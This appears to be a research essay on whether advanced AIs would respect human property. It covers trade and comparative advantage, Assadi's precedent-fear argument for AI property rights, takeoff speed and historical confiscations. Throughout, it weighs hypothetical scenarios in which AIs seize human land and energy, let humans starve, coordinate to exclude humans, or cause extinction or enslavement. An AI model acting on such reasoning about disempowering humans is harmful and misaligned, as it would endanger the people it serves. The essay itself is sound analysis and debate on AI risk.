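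Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can become more valuable as AIs improve, because the AIs' time is worth more. They are right, but the human's resources also become worth more. Suppose the AI learns to make 1,000 designs an hour but can still do only 50 repairs in that time. It could now make 20 designs in the time each repair takes, so the human's 5 repairs can save it up to 99 designs an hour after it has paid her. But a second AI running on her resources would make 1,000, so trading with her is still worth only about a tenth as much as replacing her.

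### Sunlight and horses

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticizes the appeal to comparative advantage in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which responds to people who think that machines would leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of resources elsewhere. He imagines superintelligences surrounding the Sun with collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce their income by about 0.000000045%. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily afford but wouldn't necessarily pay.

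Humans might offer superintelligences something in return for Earth's sunlight, as someone might try to sell Arnault a cookie for $77. Arnault would buy the cookie only if he would get more than $77 of enjoyment from it and couldn't buy it for less elsewhere. Similarly, humans would have to use the sunlight to make something that superintelligences valued more than anything the superintelligences could make with it themselves. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if humans could do this.

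Yudkowsky accepts the theory of comparative advantage and gives an example in which trade saves the more productive country 1 hour of work in 26 and the less productive one 5 hours in 50. But he objects that the theory assumes everyone's labour will go on existing. When cars replaced horses, people sent horses to glue factories. A horse could still pull a cart, and there must have been some task at which its comparative disadvantage was smallest, but "It's not always profitable to pay horses enough hay for them to live on." He makes a similar point about Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

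*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) adds that the theory predicts mutual gains only under certain conditions. One side has no need to pay the other if it can force the other to work or take its resources. Salib and Goldstein's contracts are meant to prevent both, but they can do so only while somebody can enforce them.

Unlike horses, humans own property. A landowner whose labour was worthless could still live on her rent if the machines respected her title. But in the argument from trade, their reason to respect it was the value of her labour.

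By Yudkowsky's figures, even a weak reason of another kind might be enough to protect Earth. A superintelligence that valued wealth in proportion to its amount would lose more from a one-in-a-billion chance of forfeiting everything than from giving up Earth's sunlight. Guive Assadi's argument for property rights depends on such a risk and doesn't require human labour to be worth anything. Yudkowsky also grants that machines could spare the sunlight if they cared about humans, but he disputes the claim that they would do so without caring.

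### What humans could still sell

Salib and Goldstein argue that human work may last longer than most people expect, but they do not claim it will last forever. One reason is that AIs might remain worse than humans at some jobs, because training data is scarce or because hands are better than robots for delicate tasks. AIs trained on human writing might even come to prefer that humans do certain things, though Salib and Goldstein call this speculative. They expect AIs to become more efficient than humans at everything eventually.

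After that, the outcome depends on which resource the AIs are short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible, a task that never ends because there are infinitely many. If it is short of computer chips, it will not want to use any of them to control robots that maintain its machines. It can instead hire humans, who don't need chips to do the work, and pay them in vaccines, which it can make with few resources. If it is short of energy, humans are competing with it for what it needs most. Salib and Goldstein write that it would then have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let humans starve.

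In the earlier example, a shortage of chips means that the human's food and land cannot run a second AI, so the first AI gains much less by taking them. But chips are manufactured, so AIs that are short of them will want to build more factories and power stations, which need land and energy. The shortage protects humans only while something other than land and energy limits chip production. Salib and Goldstein suggest that powerful AIs would be good at removing shortages, for example by developing fusion power. That would help humans if it made energy so cheap that nobody wanted theirs, but AIs equally good at making chips would end the shortage that had kept humans in work.

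Their other economic argument relies on cost disease. When one industry becomes much more productive, its prices fall, and people may spend a larger share of their money on things that are still slow to produce. Farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy in the 20th century for this reason. Suppose someone buys one machine-made good and one hour of human care for $1 each, so care is half of her spending. If the price of the good falls to 1 cent and she buys two, care becomes 98% of her spending. In this way, human work could become a larger part of the economy as machines improve.

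The result depends on machines not providing an acceptable substitute for the care. If a robot offers it for 1 cent as well, the human share may disappear. When humans pay each other for care, their sector may grow, but AIs gain nothing from it and so have no additional reason to leave humans alone. For cost disease to make humans safer, AIs would have to want something that only humans could supply.

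Even if humans can still trade with AIs, the pay may be too low to live on. Filan raised this with Salib and said he believed the researcher Matthew Barnett had argued that such low wages were very plausible. Salib agreed that nothing guarantees any particular wage. If far more people can do a job than AIs need, competition will push the workers' pay towards zero.

Humans can also sell their land and other resources. Salib and Goldstein note that this gives AIs a reason for peace only until the resources have changed hands. The landowners in Tegmark's mixed zones live on the proceeds of such sales. Once the AIs have bought all the land they want, the wish to trade no longer gives them a reason to keep paying the landowners.

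### Trading with ants

People who doubt that superintelligences would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. The usual explanation is that ants are so weak and unskilled that they have nothing to offer, and humans could take it if they did. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argues that this explanation is broadly wrong. Ants could do many useful things, such as cleaning places too small for human hands, and people could easily give them food in return. She says the obstacle is that humans cannot tell ants what they want or what they would give for it. Humans cannot even warn ants to move out of the way. AIs will be able to talk to humans, so Grace thinks the comparison fails. She adds that humans will at some point be less useful to AIs than ants would be to humans if humans could talk to them.

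Filan doubts that a shared language will be enough to make trade with humans worthwhile. A superintelligence might design server rooms in which some parts can be cleaned only with a certain brush and others must never be touched. It could explain these rules in perfect English and still find that teaching a human took longer than doing the job. Salib accepts that such obstacles can prevent trades that would otherwise benefit both sides.

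Other animals show that some exchange is possible with very little communication. Beekeepers cannot negotiate with bees, but they can keep a colony by making its hive more attractive than the alternatives. Monkeys in Bali steal tourists' belongings and return them in exchange for snacks. Salib and Goldstein mention small cleaner fish that swim safely into predators' mouths and eat the debris on their teeth. The predator could swallow the fish, but it would then have to find another cleaner.

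Horses were much easier to instruct than ants or bees, and they worked closely with people for thousands of years, but this did not save them when engines became cheaper. Better communication lets two sides make whatever trades are worth making, but it cannot make a worker's labor worth more than her upkeep. A predator doesn't eat cleaner fish because it has no better way to clean its teeth, whereas a superintelligence could design a machine to do the job.

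## Fear of being the next target as a reason to respect property

Machines might leave a human's land alone even if they had no use for her labour, because seizing the land could put their own property at risk. In the calculation above, this risk is part of L, the later losses that a taker expects.

### One law for humans and machines

Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want, and most preferred weak, stupid and short-lived ones that would stay below humans in status. Experts at a recent workshop were willing to accept powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were missing the main point.

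Hanson asks readers to imagine that they have to leave their country and choose another. They would want people they liked, cheap goods, demand for their skills, and protection from theft and violence. Few would look for a nation of short, sickly people or study surveys of national values. A retiree would care less about demand for her skills but would still want the other three. Hanson expects humans to be in the retiree's position once robots are vastly more capable than they are. If the robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves, he thinks humans' "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world, though not a central one.

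In a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson compares the fear of robots to the fear of foreigners. People keep the peace with distant strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties. These don't require shared values, but each side has to know how the other will behave. He recommends that humans and machines live intermingled, so that many alliances of shared interest include both, and that the law treat them as similarly as possible. Tegmark's human-only zones go against both recommendations.

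The comparison with retirees has a weakness. Workers in most countries expect to retire one day, so a law that let them rob the retired would threaten them too, whereas no machine expects to become human. Hanson's single law would solve this problem, but he presents it as something for humans to create and preserve, and doesn't explain why machines would keep it once they could change it.

### A separate law for machines

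Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs could honour each other's property and ignore humans'. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine two AIs agreeing to leave each other's things alone. The agreement need not recognise that most of the Earth belongs to humans. They also argue that an AI that robbed humans would not get a reputation as a thief among other AIs, just as a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn does not alarm his neighbours. They add that AIs may be able to establish trust in ways that leave humans out, such as inspecting each other's minds.

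They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions. They can't predict when or how the arrangement would end, but they expect the city's humans to gain almost all the power.

In the first example, the man's taking of the eggs doesn't make his neighbours worry about their own property, because none of them holds property the way a hen holds her nest. Suppose he had instead taken over the farm of an old woman down the road who could no longer work or defend it. Her title deed is the same kind of document as theirs, so even strong neighbours might start to worry. The dispute is therefore partly about how machines would classify human owners. Machines would be more likely to see humans as owners like themselves if both had long held property under the same courts and registries.

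### Property as a focal point

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi tries to explain why machines would obey a shared law. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. Like Salib and Goldstein, he wants AIs to have property rights, but he allows for humans who live only on income from what they own.

He argues that seizing all of one group's property harms everyone else in two ways. Other owners fear that they will be next, and even those who lose nothing find less to buy, because people who might soon lose their earnings stop working and investing. A restaurant owner who expected to lose her restaurant might not bother to clean the floors. He cites War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt to do without private property, as a historical example.

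Assadi's main example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily defeat them in a war. They care somewhat about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks they leave Alaska alone mainly because taking everything would destroy trust in property rights and wreck the economy. They would also gain fairly little, about $3,000 per person.

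This example is a thought experiment, and Assadi accepts that it isn't historical evidence. Alaskans have votes, guns, jobs and relatives elsewhere, so we can't infer from their safety how much fear of precedent would protect a group that had none of these.

Assadi describes secure property as a focal point that doesn't depend on affection, equal strength, shared values or direct trade. Suppose some AIs wanted to replace the rule that all owners keep what they have. They might exclude owners who do no work, fall below a certain level of intelligence, run on old hardware or are biological. An AI that was safe under one of these rules could lose everything under another, and it couldn't be sure which one the others would choose. The existing rule has the advantage that everyone already knows it and has seen others follow it.

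Fear of being the next target can preserve a division of wealth even without law. In *Pillage and property*, Jordan models a world in which any coalition can rob a weaker one with certainty and at no cost, yet finds that some divisions are stable. Suppose power equals wealth, and machines X, Y and Z own 50, 25 and 25. If X robbed Y, it would have 75 and could then rob Z. Z therefore sides with Y, and X cannot win because their combined power equals its own.

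Now suppose that Z has only 24 and a human has the remaining 1. If X took her property, X would have 51 against 49 and could rob everyone else, so Y and Z have a reason to defend her. But Z could safely take the 1. The division would then be 50, 25 and 25 again, and neither X nor Y would be in any more danger than before. If only power mattered, the machines would protect a human from a robber only if her property would make the robber strong enough to threaten the others. Assadi's argument requires the machines to object to the seizure itself, whoever carries it out.

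### Giving machines something to lose

An AI that owns nothing has no reason to fear for its property, so Assadi would let AIs earn wages, refuse work and hold anything a human can own. He would limit these rights to AIs whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations. In a February 2026 interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi said he did not think the models of the time qualified.

Companies would have little reason to pay for training an AI that could leave and keep its wages. Assadi answers that they would have to build AIs that wanted to repay them, which would give them a commercial reason to solve alignment, the problem of giving AIs the goals their makers intend. But an AI that willingly handed over all its wages would have no property to lose. Filan adds in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that if companies could align AIs this well, humans would have much less need for property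 rights as protection.

Assadi agrees that his proposal would have little point if alignment were sure to work forever. He expects alignment to be fairly easy for early AIs, but thinks values will drift as developers create and copy later generations. By then, he wants AIs to depend on a system that also protects humans. He also suggests a compromise in which the maker receives a fixed share of an AI's income and the AI keeps the rest, which would let it build up savings from the start.

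### Machines that become obsolete

In the interview, Assadi imagines an economy with three grades of AI, from A (the weakest) to C (the best). Humans own property but do no useful work. If the AIs took the humans' property, the A AIs would be the weakest owners left and would have reason to fear being next.

Filan replies that the machines could rob the humans and then stop, with an obvious place to draw the line, because the A AIs still do useful work and the humans don't. Assadi answers that the A AIs will probably become useless too as better machines replace them, but will still own what they have saved, which would put them in the same position as the humans. A rule that useless owners may be robbed is therefore bad for any AI that expects to outlive its usefulness. His argument still applies when human labour is worthless because, in his account, the humans' uselessness makes their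 treatment a precedent for obsolete machines.

The answer depends on AIs expecting to fall behind. If engineers could keep upgrading old AIs, the A AIs might never become obsolete. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thinks AIs would be easier to upgrade because engineers can record how they trained an AI, examine its artificial neurons, and design it for later improvement. An upload would share some of these advantages, but engineers would not have designed the brain it came from.

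Progress might also stop once somebody had built the most efficient AI that physics allows. Assadi suggests that the economy could keep changing even then, because a society's tastes and organizations do. For example, the AIs that are best at making one fashionable toy might not be the best at making the next. He also suggests that AIs might want to stop working and enjoy their wealth, but he doesn't want the argument to depend on this. Filan points out that developers would prefer AIs that didn't want to retire.

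### How much fear is enough

Suppose an A AI owns property worth 100 and would receive another 2 as its share if the humans' property were seized. Opposing the seizure would cost it 1. If the seizure goes ahead, the probability that the A AI later loses everything rises from zero to p. It can expect to have 102 × (1 − p) if it goes along with the seizure and 99 if it stops it, so it should oppose the seizure if p is above about 3%.

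The threshold changes a great deal with the details.

| Circumstances | Added risk needed before the A AI opposes |
|---|---|
| Its share is 2 and its opposition is sure to succeed | 3% |
| Its share is 20 instead of 2 | 17.5% |
| Its own loss would come 30 years later, and it discounts the future at 5% a year | 13% |
| Its opposition has a 10% chance of stopping the seizure | 23% |
| Its opposition has a 1% chance of stopping the seizure | 75% |

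The last two rows assume that the seizure will certainly go ahead if this AI does nothing, and that an AI that opposes it and fails gets no share. They show why a threat to all weaker machines may not lead any one of them to oppose it. Each would rather let another bear the burden. Kimbrough's simulated agents faced the same problem when they could help defend other agents' claims.

The risk p is the chance that the AI becomes obsolete while it still owns property, multiplied by the chance that the others would then apply the precedent to it. If the AI puts these chances at 50% and 10%, p is 5%, which is enough only in the first row of the table. Only the risk added by taking the humans' property counts, so an AI that expected stronger machines to rob it whatever happened to the humans would have no reason to protect them.

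By these numbers, fear of precedent also seems to protect humans better when they own little compared with the machines, as they do in Tegmark's world. At the start, though, humans own almost everything. An AI with property worth 1 that stood to gain 50 from a seizure would go along with it unless it was more than 98% sure of losing everything afterwards, even if it would lose nothing by opposing it. Fear of precedent could protect humans only after machines had become rich themselves, so until then something else has to, such as the machines' weakness or good alignment.

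### Strikes and copies

The strongest AIs might never become obsolete, so Filan considers a group of AIs that do 60% of the work and have no stronger AIs to fear. Weaker AIs do the other 40%, and humans do none. Assadi argues that if the strongest AIs robbed the humans, the weaker AIs might go on strike or demand higher wages because they no longer expected to keep what they earned. The strongest AIs might survive this, but the humans' property might not be worth the expense.

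Filan replies that the top AIs could seize weaker AIs' computers and use them to run copies of themselves. Conquerors of Alaska could not fill it with copies of themselves, so seizure is more tempting for software than for people. Assadi responds that computers are much easier to break than land, so weak AIs that expected an attack could destroy their own data centre and leave nothing to steal. Filan thinks owners might protect computers better as they became more valuable. Both regard the question as open.

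Copying also makes buying computers more attractive. If a C AI can do more with a computer than an A AI can, it can pay the A AI more than the computer currently earns. Copying strengthens the case for robbing weaker machines only to the extent that seizing their computers costs less than buying them.

Assadi's other reply is that an efficient economy may always need small, cheap models for simple, repetitive work, so if the top AIs destroyed the existing ones, they would have to build more. This gives the top AIs a reason to have small models around, but it doesn't oblige them to respect the existing models' savings, because they could build replacements that owned nothing and didn't want to own anything.

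Filan also worries that after one AI seized human property, the others would have less reason to hold back. Even if robbing humans were irrational for nearly every AI, each might have a 0.5% chance of doing it anyway. If these chances were independent, the chance of at least one seizure would be 39% with 100 AIs and 92% with 500. A large and varied population makes it harder for AIs to conspire, but it also makes a first seizure more likely. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but he hopes that AIs would police one another to protect the system, so that a single robbery would not become a new focal point.

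### Pigs and the next generation

If strong creatures spared weaker ones to set an example for stronger ones that came later, humans might already spare animals for this reason. Filan points out that people kill pigs even though they may soon live beside machines that could treat humans the same way.

Assadi replies that animals don't respect one another's lives either, so humans aren't breaking any system of mutual restraint with them. Filan answers that the victims' conduct is irrelevant to the argument, because the A AIs are supposed to spare humans on account of what stronger AIs might later do to the A AIs. Assadi agrees that humans haven't spared pigs, but insists that reciprocity matters, since he would expect humans who went around attacking AIs to fare badly.

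He also thinks people have a stronger motive for killing pigs than machines would have for killing humans. Pigs are unusually good to eat, whereas human bodies contain very little of the matter that humans control. That makes people's bodies safer than their land, but most of what a rentier needs to protect is outside her body.

Assadi's best reply is that few people have ever considered that more intelligent machines might follow them, whereas AIs will know from the start that there will be later AIs. He half-seriously considers becoming a vegetarian again because of the argument. Filan observes that people who work on AI risk have thought about successors more than almost anyone, but his impression is that most of them still eat meat. They may doubt that their diet will affect how a future machine behaves. An AI would have a better reason to think its conduct mattered, because the stronger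 AIs watching it could be its neighbours and trading partners. Even so, the example suggests that knowing about its successors is not enough unless the AI also believes they will follow the precedent it sets.

### Property for a single AI

Assadi considers three rules that might replace the present one. The simplest gives all property to one superintelligence. An AI that could kill all humans unaided and build whatever it needed would have no other owners to fear and no economy to preserve. Assadi accepts that his argument would then fail, so the protection his proposal offers depends on how likely a fast takeoff is.

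The usual argument for a fast takeoff is that AIs could improve their own software, and the improved AIs could then improve it faster. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Suppose r is 2. After one doubling of total research, AIs are four times as efficient and can do research four times as fast on the same chips. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so they finish it in half the time. If r is 0.5, they become only 41% faster, so the next doubling takes 41% longer.

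The evidence about r is noisy. The lowest estimate Assadi reviews is for computer chess, and he considers it the most reliable because researchers could count actual changes to the program Stockfish. Estimates for crop yields are usually below 1, while those for semiconductors range from 2.5 to 5. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that r has exceeded 1 in recent AI research, but that research benefited from more chips and data each year. A software explosion would happen too fast for anyone to build many new chips, and the AIs would have to generate their own data, which is possible for chess but not for facts about geography. For these reasons he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 5–10%.

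Measurements from 2026 show AI abilities growing faster than before. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half of the time, based on how long they would take a skilled human. METR found in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. In the February interview, Assadi and Filan discussed 10 hours as a length still to be reached. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the length for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with 16 hours being the most its tasks could reliably measure.

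We can't infer r from this trend, because companies were adding chips throughout the period, so Assadi's estimate could still be right. But his argument needs more than the absence of an explosion. Filan has in mind a world where AIs spend a few decades working with humans and come to depend on the same property system. If abilities doubled every 89 days, they would grow about 17-fold in a year. AIs could then pass through the period of mutual dependence before they had saved much or learned to rely on human courts, even if their software never improved explosively.

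Assadi expects the transition to be gradual because AIs and humans have different strengths. People who are good at one intellectual task tend to be good at others, and AI abilities also go together, but in a different pattern. The leading models of early 2026 could solve olympiad mathematics problems but not change a light bulb. AIs will therefore overtake humans at different times in different jobs, and he thinks they will find it useful to work within human institutions in the meantime.

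Filan asked Assadi about cases between the extremes, such as one AI that pulled ahead slowly, or twenty that took off together very fast. Assadi thought both were worse than a slow takeoff with many AIs, but better than a single AI taking off fast. He put the overall risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at about 5–10% if humans followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. This estimate is separate from his figure for a software explosion, although a fast takeoff is the main danger he has in mind.

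### Property for the best coordinators

Another possible rule would protect only AIs that were far better than humans at acting together. Property rights help separate owners avoid conflict, and AIs that never came into conflict would have no use for them. Assadi doubts that any group of AIs would avoid conflict entirely. Even perfectly rational parties may fail to agree when each has private information and would lose an advantage by revealing it, or when neither can commit to keeping a bargain. He expects AIs to reduce these problems, for example by jointly building a machine to enforce a treaty, but not to eliminate them.

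Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) puts more weight on a less extreme possibility, in which AIs keep their differences but cooperate much better with each other than with humans. They could check one another's power and still, from a human point of view, behave like a single government that nobody could restrain. The post compares humans in this position to cats, which are good at getting people to feed them and pay for their medical care but have no say when people coordinate to have them spayed.

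Assadi addresses the problem of unequal skill with the example of a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, and might not even after ten years of lessons, yet Amazon leaves his property alone. In the interview, Assadi argues that each party can take part in whatever level of commerce it understands, provided that both began in the same system of property. Amazon's rights are more elaborate than the ice-cream seller's basic ones. Similarly, humans could be left out of the machines' most advanced dealings and still keep their houses and shares.

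The comparison between Amazon and the man with the cart shows that a large difference in organizational skill need not lead to theft. But Amazon has no army, and the man could call the police if it took his cart. Amazon also needs the goodwill of customers and governments made up of people much like him. The comparison would be closer to the case of superintelligences and humans if Amazon ran the police and the courts and sold only to companies like itself.

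Filan suspects that AIs will discover some form of coordination as far beyond humans as trade is beyond ants. Humans were the first species to build a technological civilization, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they already had every important ability for coordinating. His most concrete suggestion is that AIs might simulate one another accurately enough to predict whether a partner would cheat. Assadi thinks AIs could do the same with a human partner by simulating an upload. He also argues that further breakthroughs would help humans, because AIs that had made one would fear being left out of the next. Once no breakthroughs remained, this fear would disappear, and humans would have to rely on the threat of a strike by weaker AIs.

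### Property for AIs alone

The third rule would protect every AI and no human. AIs that adopted it would be drawing the line that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, with humans on the same side as the hen. This rule is harder for Assadi to answer than one based on usefulness or skill, because an obsolete AI would still be an AI, and robbing humans would give it no reason to expect to be robbed next.

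Assadi replies that most natural ways of dividing the world do not lead to war, and those that do rarely lead to extermination. He asks why the sides should be AIs and humans, when mixed coalitions or rival coalitions of AIs are also possible. This shows that a line between AIs and humans isn't inevitable, but machines could find it convenient without hating humans or fighting a long war with them, as long as they expected one another to respect it.

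They would be less likely to expect this if the law and the economy did not already separate the two groups. Suppose an AI has lent 60 to a human against land worth 100. If another AI seized the land without honouring the loan, it would be robbing the lender too, so the lender would have an immediate reason to object, apart from any concern about precedent. Uploads would make the groups even harder to separate, especially if they owned property jointly with human relatives.

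Assadi thinks that denying rights to AIs would make the line between humans and AIs much clearer, because every human would be a possible owner and every AI a possible possession. He compares such AIs to slaves, whose revolts have sometimes led to indiscriminate massacres of free people. From conquests of peoples such as the Cherokee and the Tasmanians, he concludes that humans would be in most danger if they suddenly met a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs. If many kinds of AI instead developed slowly inside firms that humans also owned and worked for, he thinks relations between humans and AIs would be more like those between Amazon and the ice-cream seller.

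## What happened to weaker owners in history

If Assadi's argument is right, then when a strong group takes everything from a weaker one, other owners should begin to fear for their own property, and the damage to the economy should leave the takers worse off. This is roughly what happened in Soviet Russia and British India, but not in the cases of England's monasteries, landlords in Japan and Taiwan, the Cherokee and Aboriginal Tasmanians.

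### War Communism in Russia

The Bolsheviks began taking property as soon as they came to power in November 1917. They started with the estates of the aristocracy and the lands and treasures of the church (Harrison and Markevich, 2012, *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*). They nationalized the banks in January 1918 and large factories in June, and by November 1920 they had taken over workshops with only one or two workers. From the summer of 1918 they also requisitioned peasants' grain at fixed prices far below market value to feed the towns and the Red Army.

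Assadi told Filan that industrial output then fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds. We can check this against *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011), which reconstructs Russia's national income from production records for nine farm products and sixty industrial ones. It values everything at 1913 prices and covers only the territory of the later Soviet Union. The table gives output as a percentage of its 1913 level.

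| Year | Agriculture | Large-scale industry | Small-scale industry | National income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 80 | 73 | 78 | 82 |
| 1918 | 61 | 31 | 74 | 50 |
| 1919 | 53 | 17 | 49 | 43 |
| 1920 | 50 | 17 | 44 | 42 |
| 1921 | 45 | 16 | 49 | 38 |
| 1922 | 54 | 22 | 54 | 44 |

Assadi's figure for industry is about right for large factories, and a little too high if we include small workshops. Wages paid in money fell even further than he said, to 4% of their real pre-war value, though factories also paid workers in goods. But the First World War had already cut national income by 18% by 1917, so we can't blame the Bolsheviks for the whole decline since 1913.

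The civil war of 1918–21 also did great damage, but the timing suggests that confiscation mattered more than combat at first. National income fell by 39% in 1918, before the Red and White armies fought their fiercest battles. About a fifth of that drop came from the break-up of the old imperial army, because national income includes the services of soldiers. Large-scale industry suffered half of its total decline that year, when the government nationalized it, while small workshops, most of them still private, lost little. This comparison is imperfect, because large factories had been supplying the old army and would have shrunk under any government after it broke up.

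Between 1917 and 1919, peasants reduced the area they sowed by a fifth in provinces where armies fought and by 12% in provinces that saw no violence. In the grain-surplus provinces of the central black-earth region, rye yields fell by more than 30% where there was fighting and by more than 20% where there was none. Most of the decline therefore occurred even without fighting nearby. The war still affected the peaceful provinces in other ways, such as through inflation of more than 20% a month.

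Peasants had little reason to grow a surplus that the government would take. The historian Lars Lih objects that they had little reason to grow one anyway, because the towns had nothing to sell them. That shortage fits half of Assadi's argument, that people stop working when there is less to buy, but it had already begun during the First World War, when factories switched to military goods. Harrison and Markevich think confiscation and rule by decree were probably the first cause of the disruption, but add that there is still no definitive study of the subject.

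The Bolsheviks gained less than they had hoped. Peasant communities took over most of the landlords' land, which won the regime some loyalty but no revenue or bread. The banks held much less usable wealth than the Bolsheviks had imagined. After several bad harvests and a drought, famine and disease may have killed more than five million people.

Assadi writes that within a few years Lenin retreated from abolishing property, but economic collapse alone did not persuade him. The Bolsheviks intensified their policies during 1920, as the fighting died down. They abandoned them in 1921, when sailors at Kronstadt and peasants in Tambov threatened a new civil war. Less than a decade later Stalin again took the peasants' grain, and 5.5 to 6.5 million people died in the famine of the early 1930s. The prospect of ruining an economy may deter someone who takes property to gain wealth, but not necessarily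 someone who cares more about power or an ideology.

Russia is also a poor test of what happens when takers single out one group, because the Bolsheviks took from almost everyone who produced anything. The peasants' experience resembles Assadi's warning, since they took the landlords' fields and then lost their own grain. But machines that took only human property would be singling out one class of owner and leaving the productive owners alone.

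### Indian princes under British rule

Assadi points out that the British did not confiscate all property in India. Some royal houses from before the conquest kept their lands throughout British rule, and the rulers of Hyderabad lost theirs only in 1948, after the British had left. Princes still governed about two-fifths of the subcontinent when British rule ended.

Weaker owners could keep title to their land and still lose most of the income from it. The East India Company, which ruled much of India before 1858, recognized local landholders in Bengal as owners in 1793 but demanded roughly nine-tenths of the rents they were supposed to collect. It sold the estates of those who fell behind. The amount it demanded was fixed, so owners who kept their estates through the first decades did better as rents rose.

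The events that followed come closest to the chain that Assadi describes. In the 1840s and 1850s the Company annexed several allied states, including Satara, Jhansi and Nagpur, when their rulers died without a natural heir. Indian custom recognized adopted sons as heirs, but the Company refused to. In 1856 it annexed the large kingdom of Awadh, citing misgovernment, and its officials then took villages from many local landlords. These seizures helped cause the great rebellion of 1857, along with grievances in the army and fears about religion. The Rani of Jhansi and many of Awadh's landlords joined the rebellion. After defeating the rebels, the British government promised to respect the princes' rights and annex no more territory. It later recognized adopted heirs and returned most of the Awadh landlords' estates.

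In this case, taking from some owners did frighten others, and the British changed course. But the frightened owners had soldiers. The princes were also useful, since they governed large areas at little cost to the British, and several of the most important helped suppress the rebellion.

In Assadi's other examples of conquerors who left property alone, they also spared owners or subjects whose authority or work they needed. He told Filan that Spain made members of the Aztec royal family Spanish nobles because this made Mexico easier to run. He also says the Mongols considered killing the people of conquered northern China and turning the land into pasture, until the official Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. These cases support Salib and Goldstein, who rely on the value of continued dealings, more than they support Assadi, whose argument is meant to protect humans with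 nothing to offer.

India's princes lost their protection once the government no longer needed them. After independence in 1947, they handed over their states to India in return for annual payments guaranteed by the constitution. When the president tried to end their privileges in 1970, the Supreme Court ruled against him. Parliament amended the constitution the following year and abolished the payments. By then the princes were living on income the state had promised them, and when it broke that promise, there was no general flight from Indian property.

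### The English monasteries

Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed about 800 religious houses and took their property. Estimates of their share of England's land range from 5% to 16%. The king had sent officials to value the church's income in 1535, and their survey showed how much there was to take, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *dissolution of the monasteries*. Monks received annual pensions. The Crown's agents stripped buildings for materials and destroyed or dispersed artistic treasures the houses had built up over centuries. Most of the land ended up with the aristocracy and gentry.

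The monasteries held their land under the same law as everyone else, and some had done so for centuries. But Henry VIII could have Parliament change the law, so it did not protect them. Tens of thousands of people in the north of England revolted in 1536, partly to defend the monasteries. Henry made them promises, waited for them to go home, and executed their leaders after further unrest.

The precedent spread, but only to other church owners. In the first act, Parliament closed only religious houses with an income below £200 a year and praised the larger ones for their good conduct. Within four years the larger ones had closed too, so their abbots would have been right to see the first closures as a threat. In 1547 the government of Henry's son took the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead.

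A landowning knight had much less to fear and might profit. Buyers of monastic land commonly paid about twenty times its yearly rent, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had expected the Crown to seize it again soon. The sales also created a powerful group with an interest in making the seizure permanent. Even when the Catholic Mary I restored the pope's authority in 1554, the new owners kept their land. The Crown's gain did not last as long, because it sold much of the property to pay for wars.

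Researchers disagree about the long-term effects of seizing the English monasteries' land. In *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2021) found that affected parishes later had more gentry, more agricultural innovation, higher yields and a larger share of people working outside farming, and that they eventually became more industrialized. The economists think that bringing the land into a commercial market left these parishes better prepared to use new technology. In a thesis at the London School of Economics, Peyton found only a small increase in service employment in parishes with more monastic land. The effect disappeared when he compared hundreds, the larger districts that contained the parishes, so he doubts that monastic land led to higher productivity.

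Neither study can rule out a general loss of confidence. Both compare places with more monastic land to places with less, so they would not detect a fear that affected landowners everywhere equally. Still, the prices buyers paid and the eventual growth of the English economy make it hard to believe any such fear was severe or lasting.

### Landlords in Japan and Taiwan

More recently, governments in East Asia took a large amount of property from one class in the land reforms after 1945. In Japan, the American-led occupation had the government buy all the leased farmland of absentee landlords. Landlords who lived in the village could keep about one hectare of leased land in most of the country, and the government bought the rest. It resold the land to the tenants at low prices. More than a third of Japan's farmland changed hands. The government paid the landlords in bonds, but rapid inflation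 soon made this compensation almost worthless. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the compensation was lawful.

Taiwan's government limited farm rents in 1949 and began buying out landlords in 1953. It let them keep about three hectares of average rice land. For the rest, it paid two and a half times the annual harvest of the main crop, mostly in bonds payable in rice or sweet potatoes, with the remainder in shares of state companies. This was better than what Japanese landlords received, but less than the land would have fetched in a free market before the reforms.

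Both economies then grew rapidly for decades, with heavy private investment. Economists dispute how much the reforms contributed, and American aid and access to export markets also helped. But owners of factories and shops did not act as though their property would be taken next. The reforms had a published limit on landholdings, so a family with one hectare knew its land was safe. The reforms also greatly increased the number of landowners. Confiscation that creates millions of new owners may strengthen support for property rights, even though it ruins the old owners.

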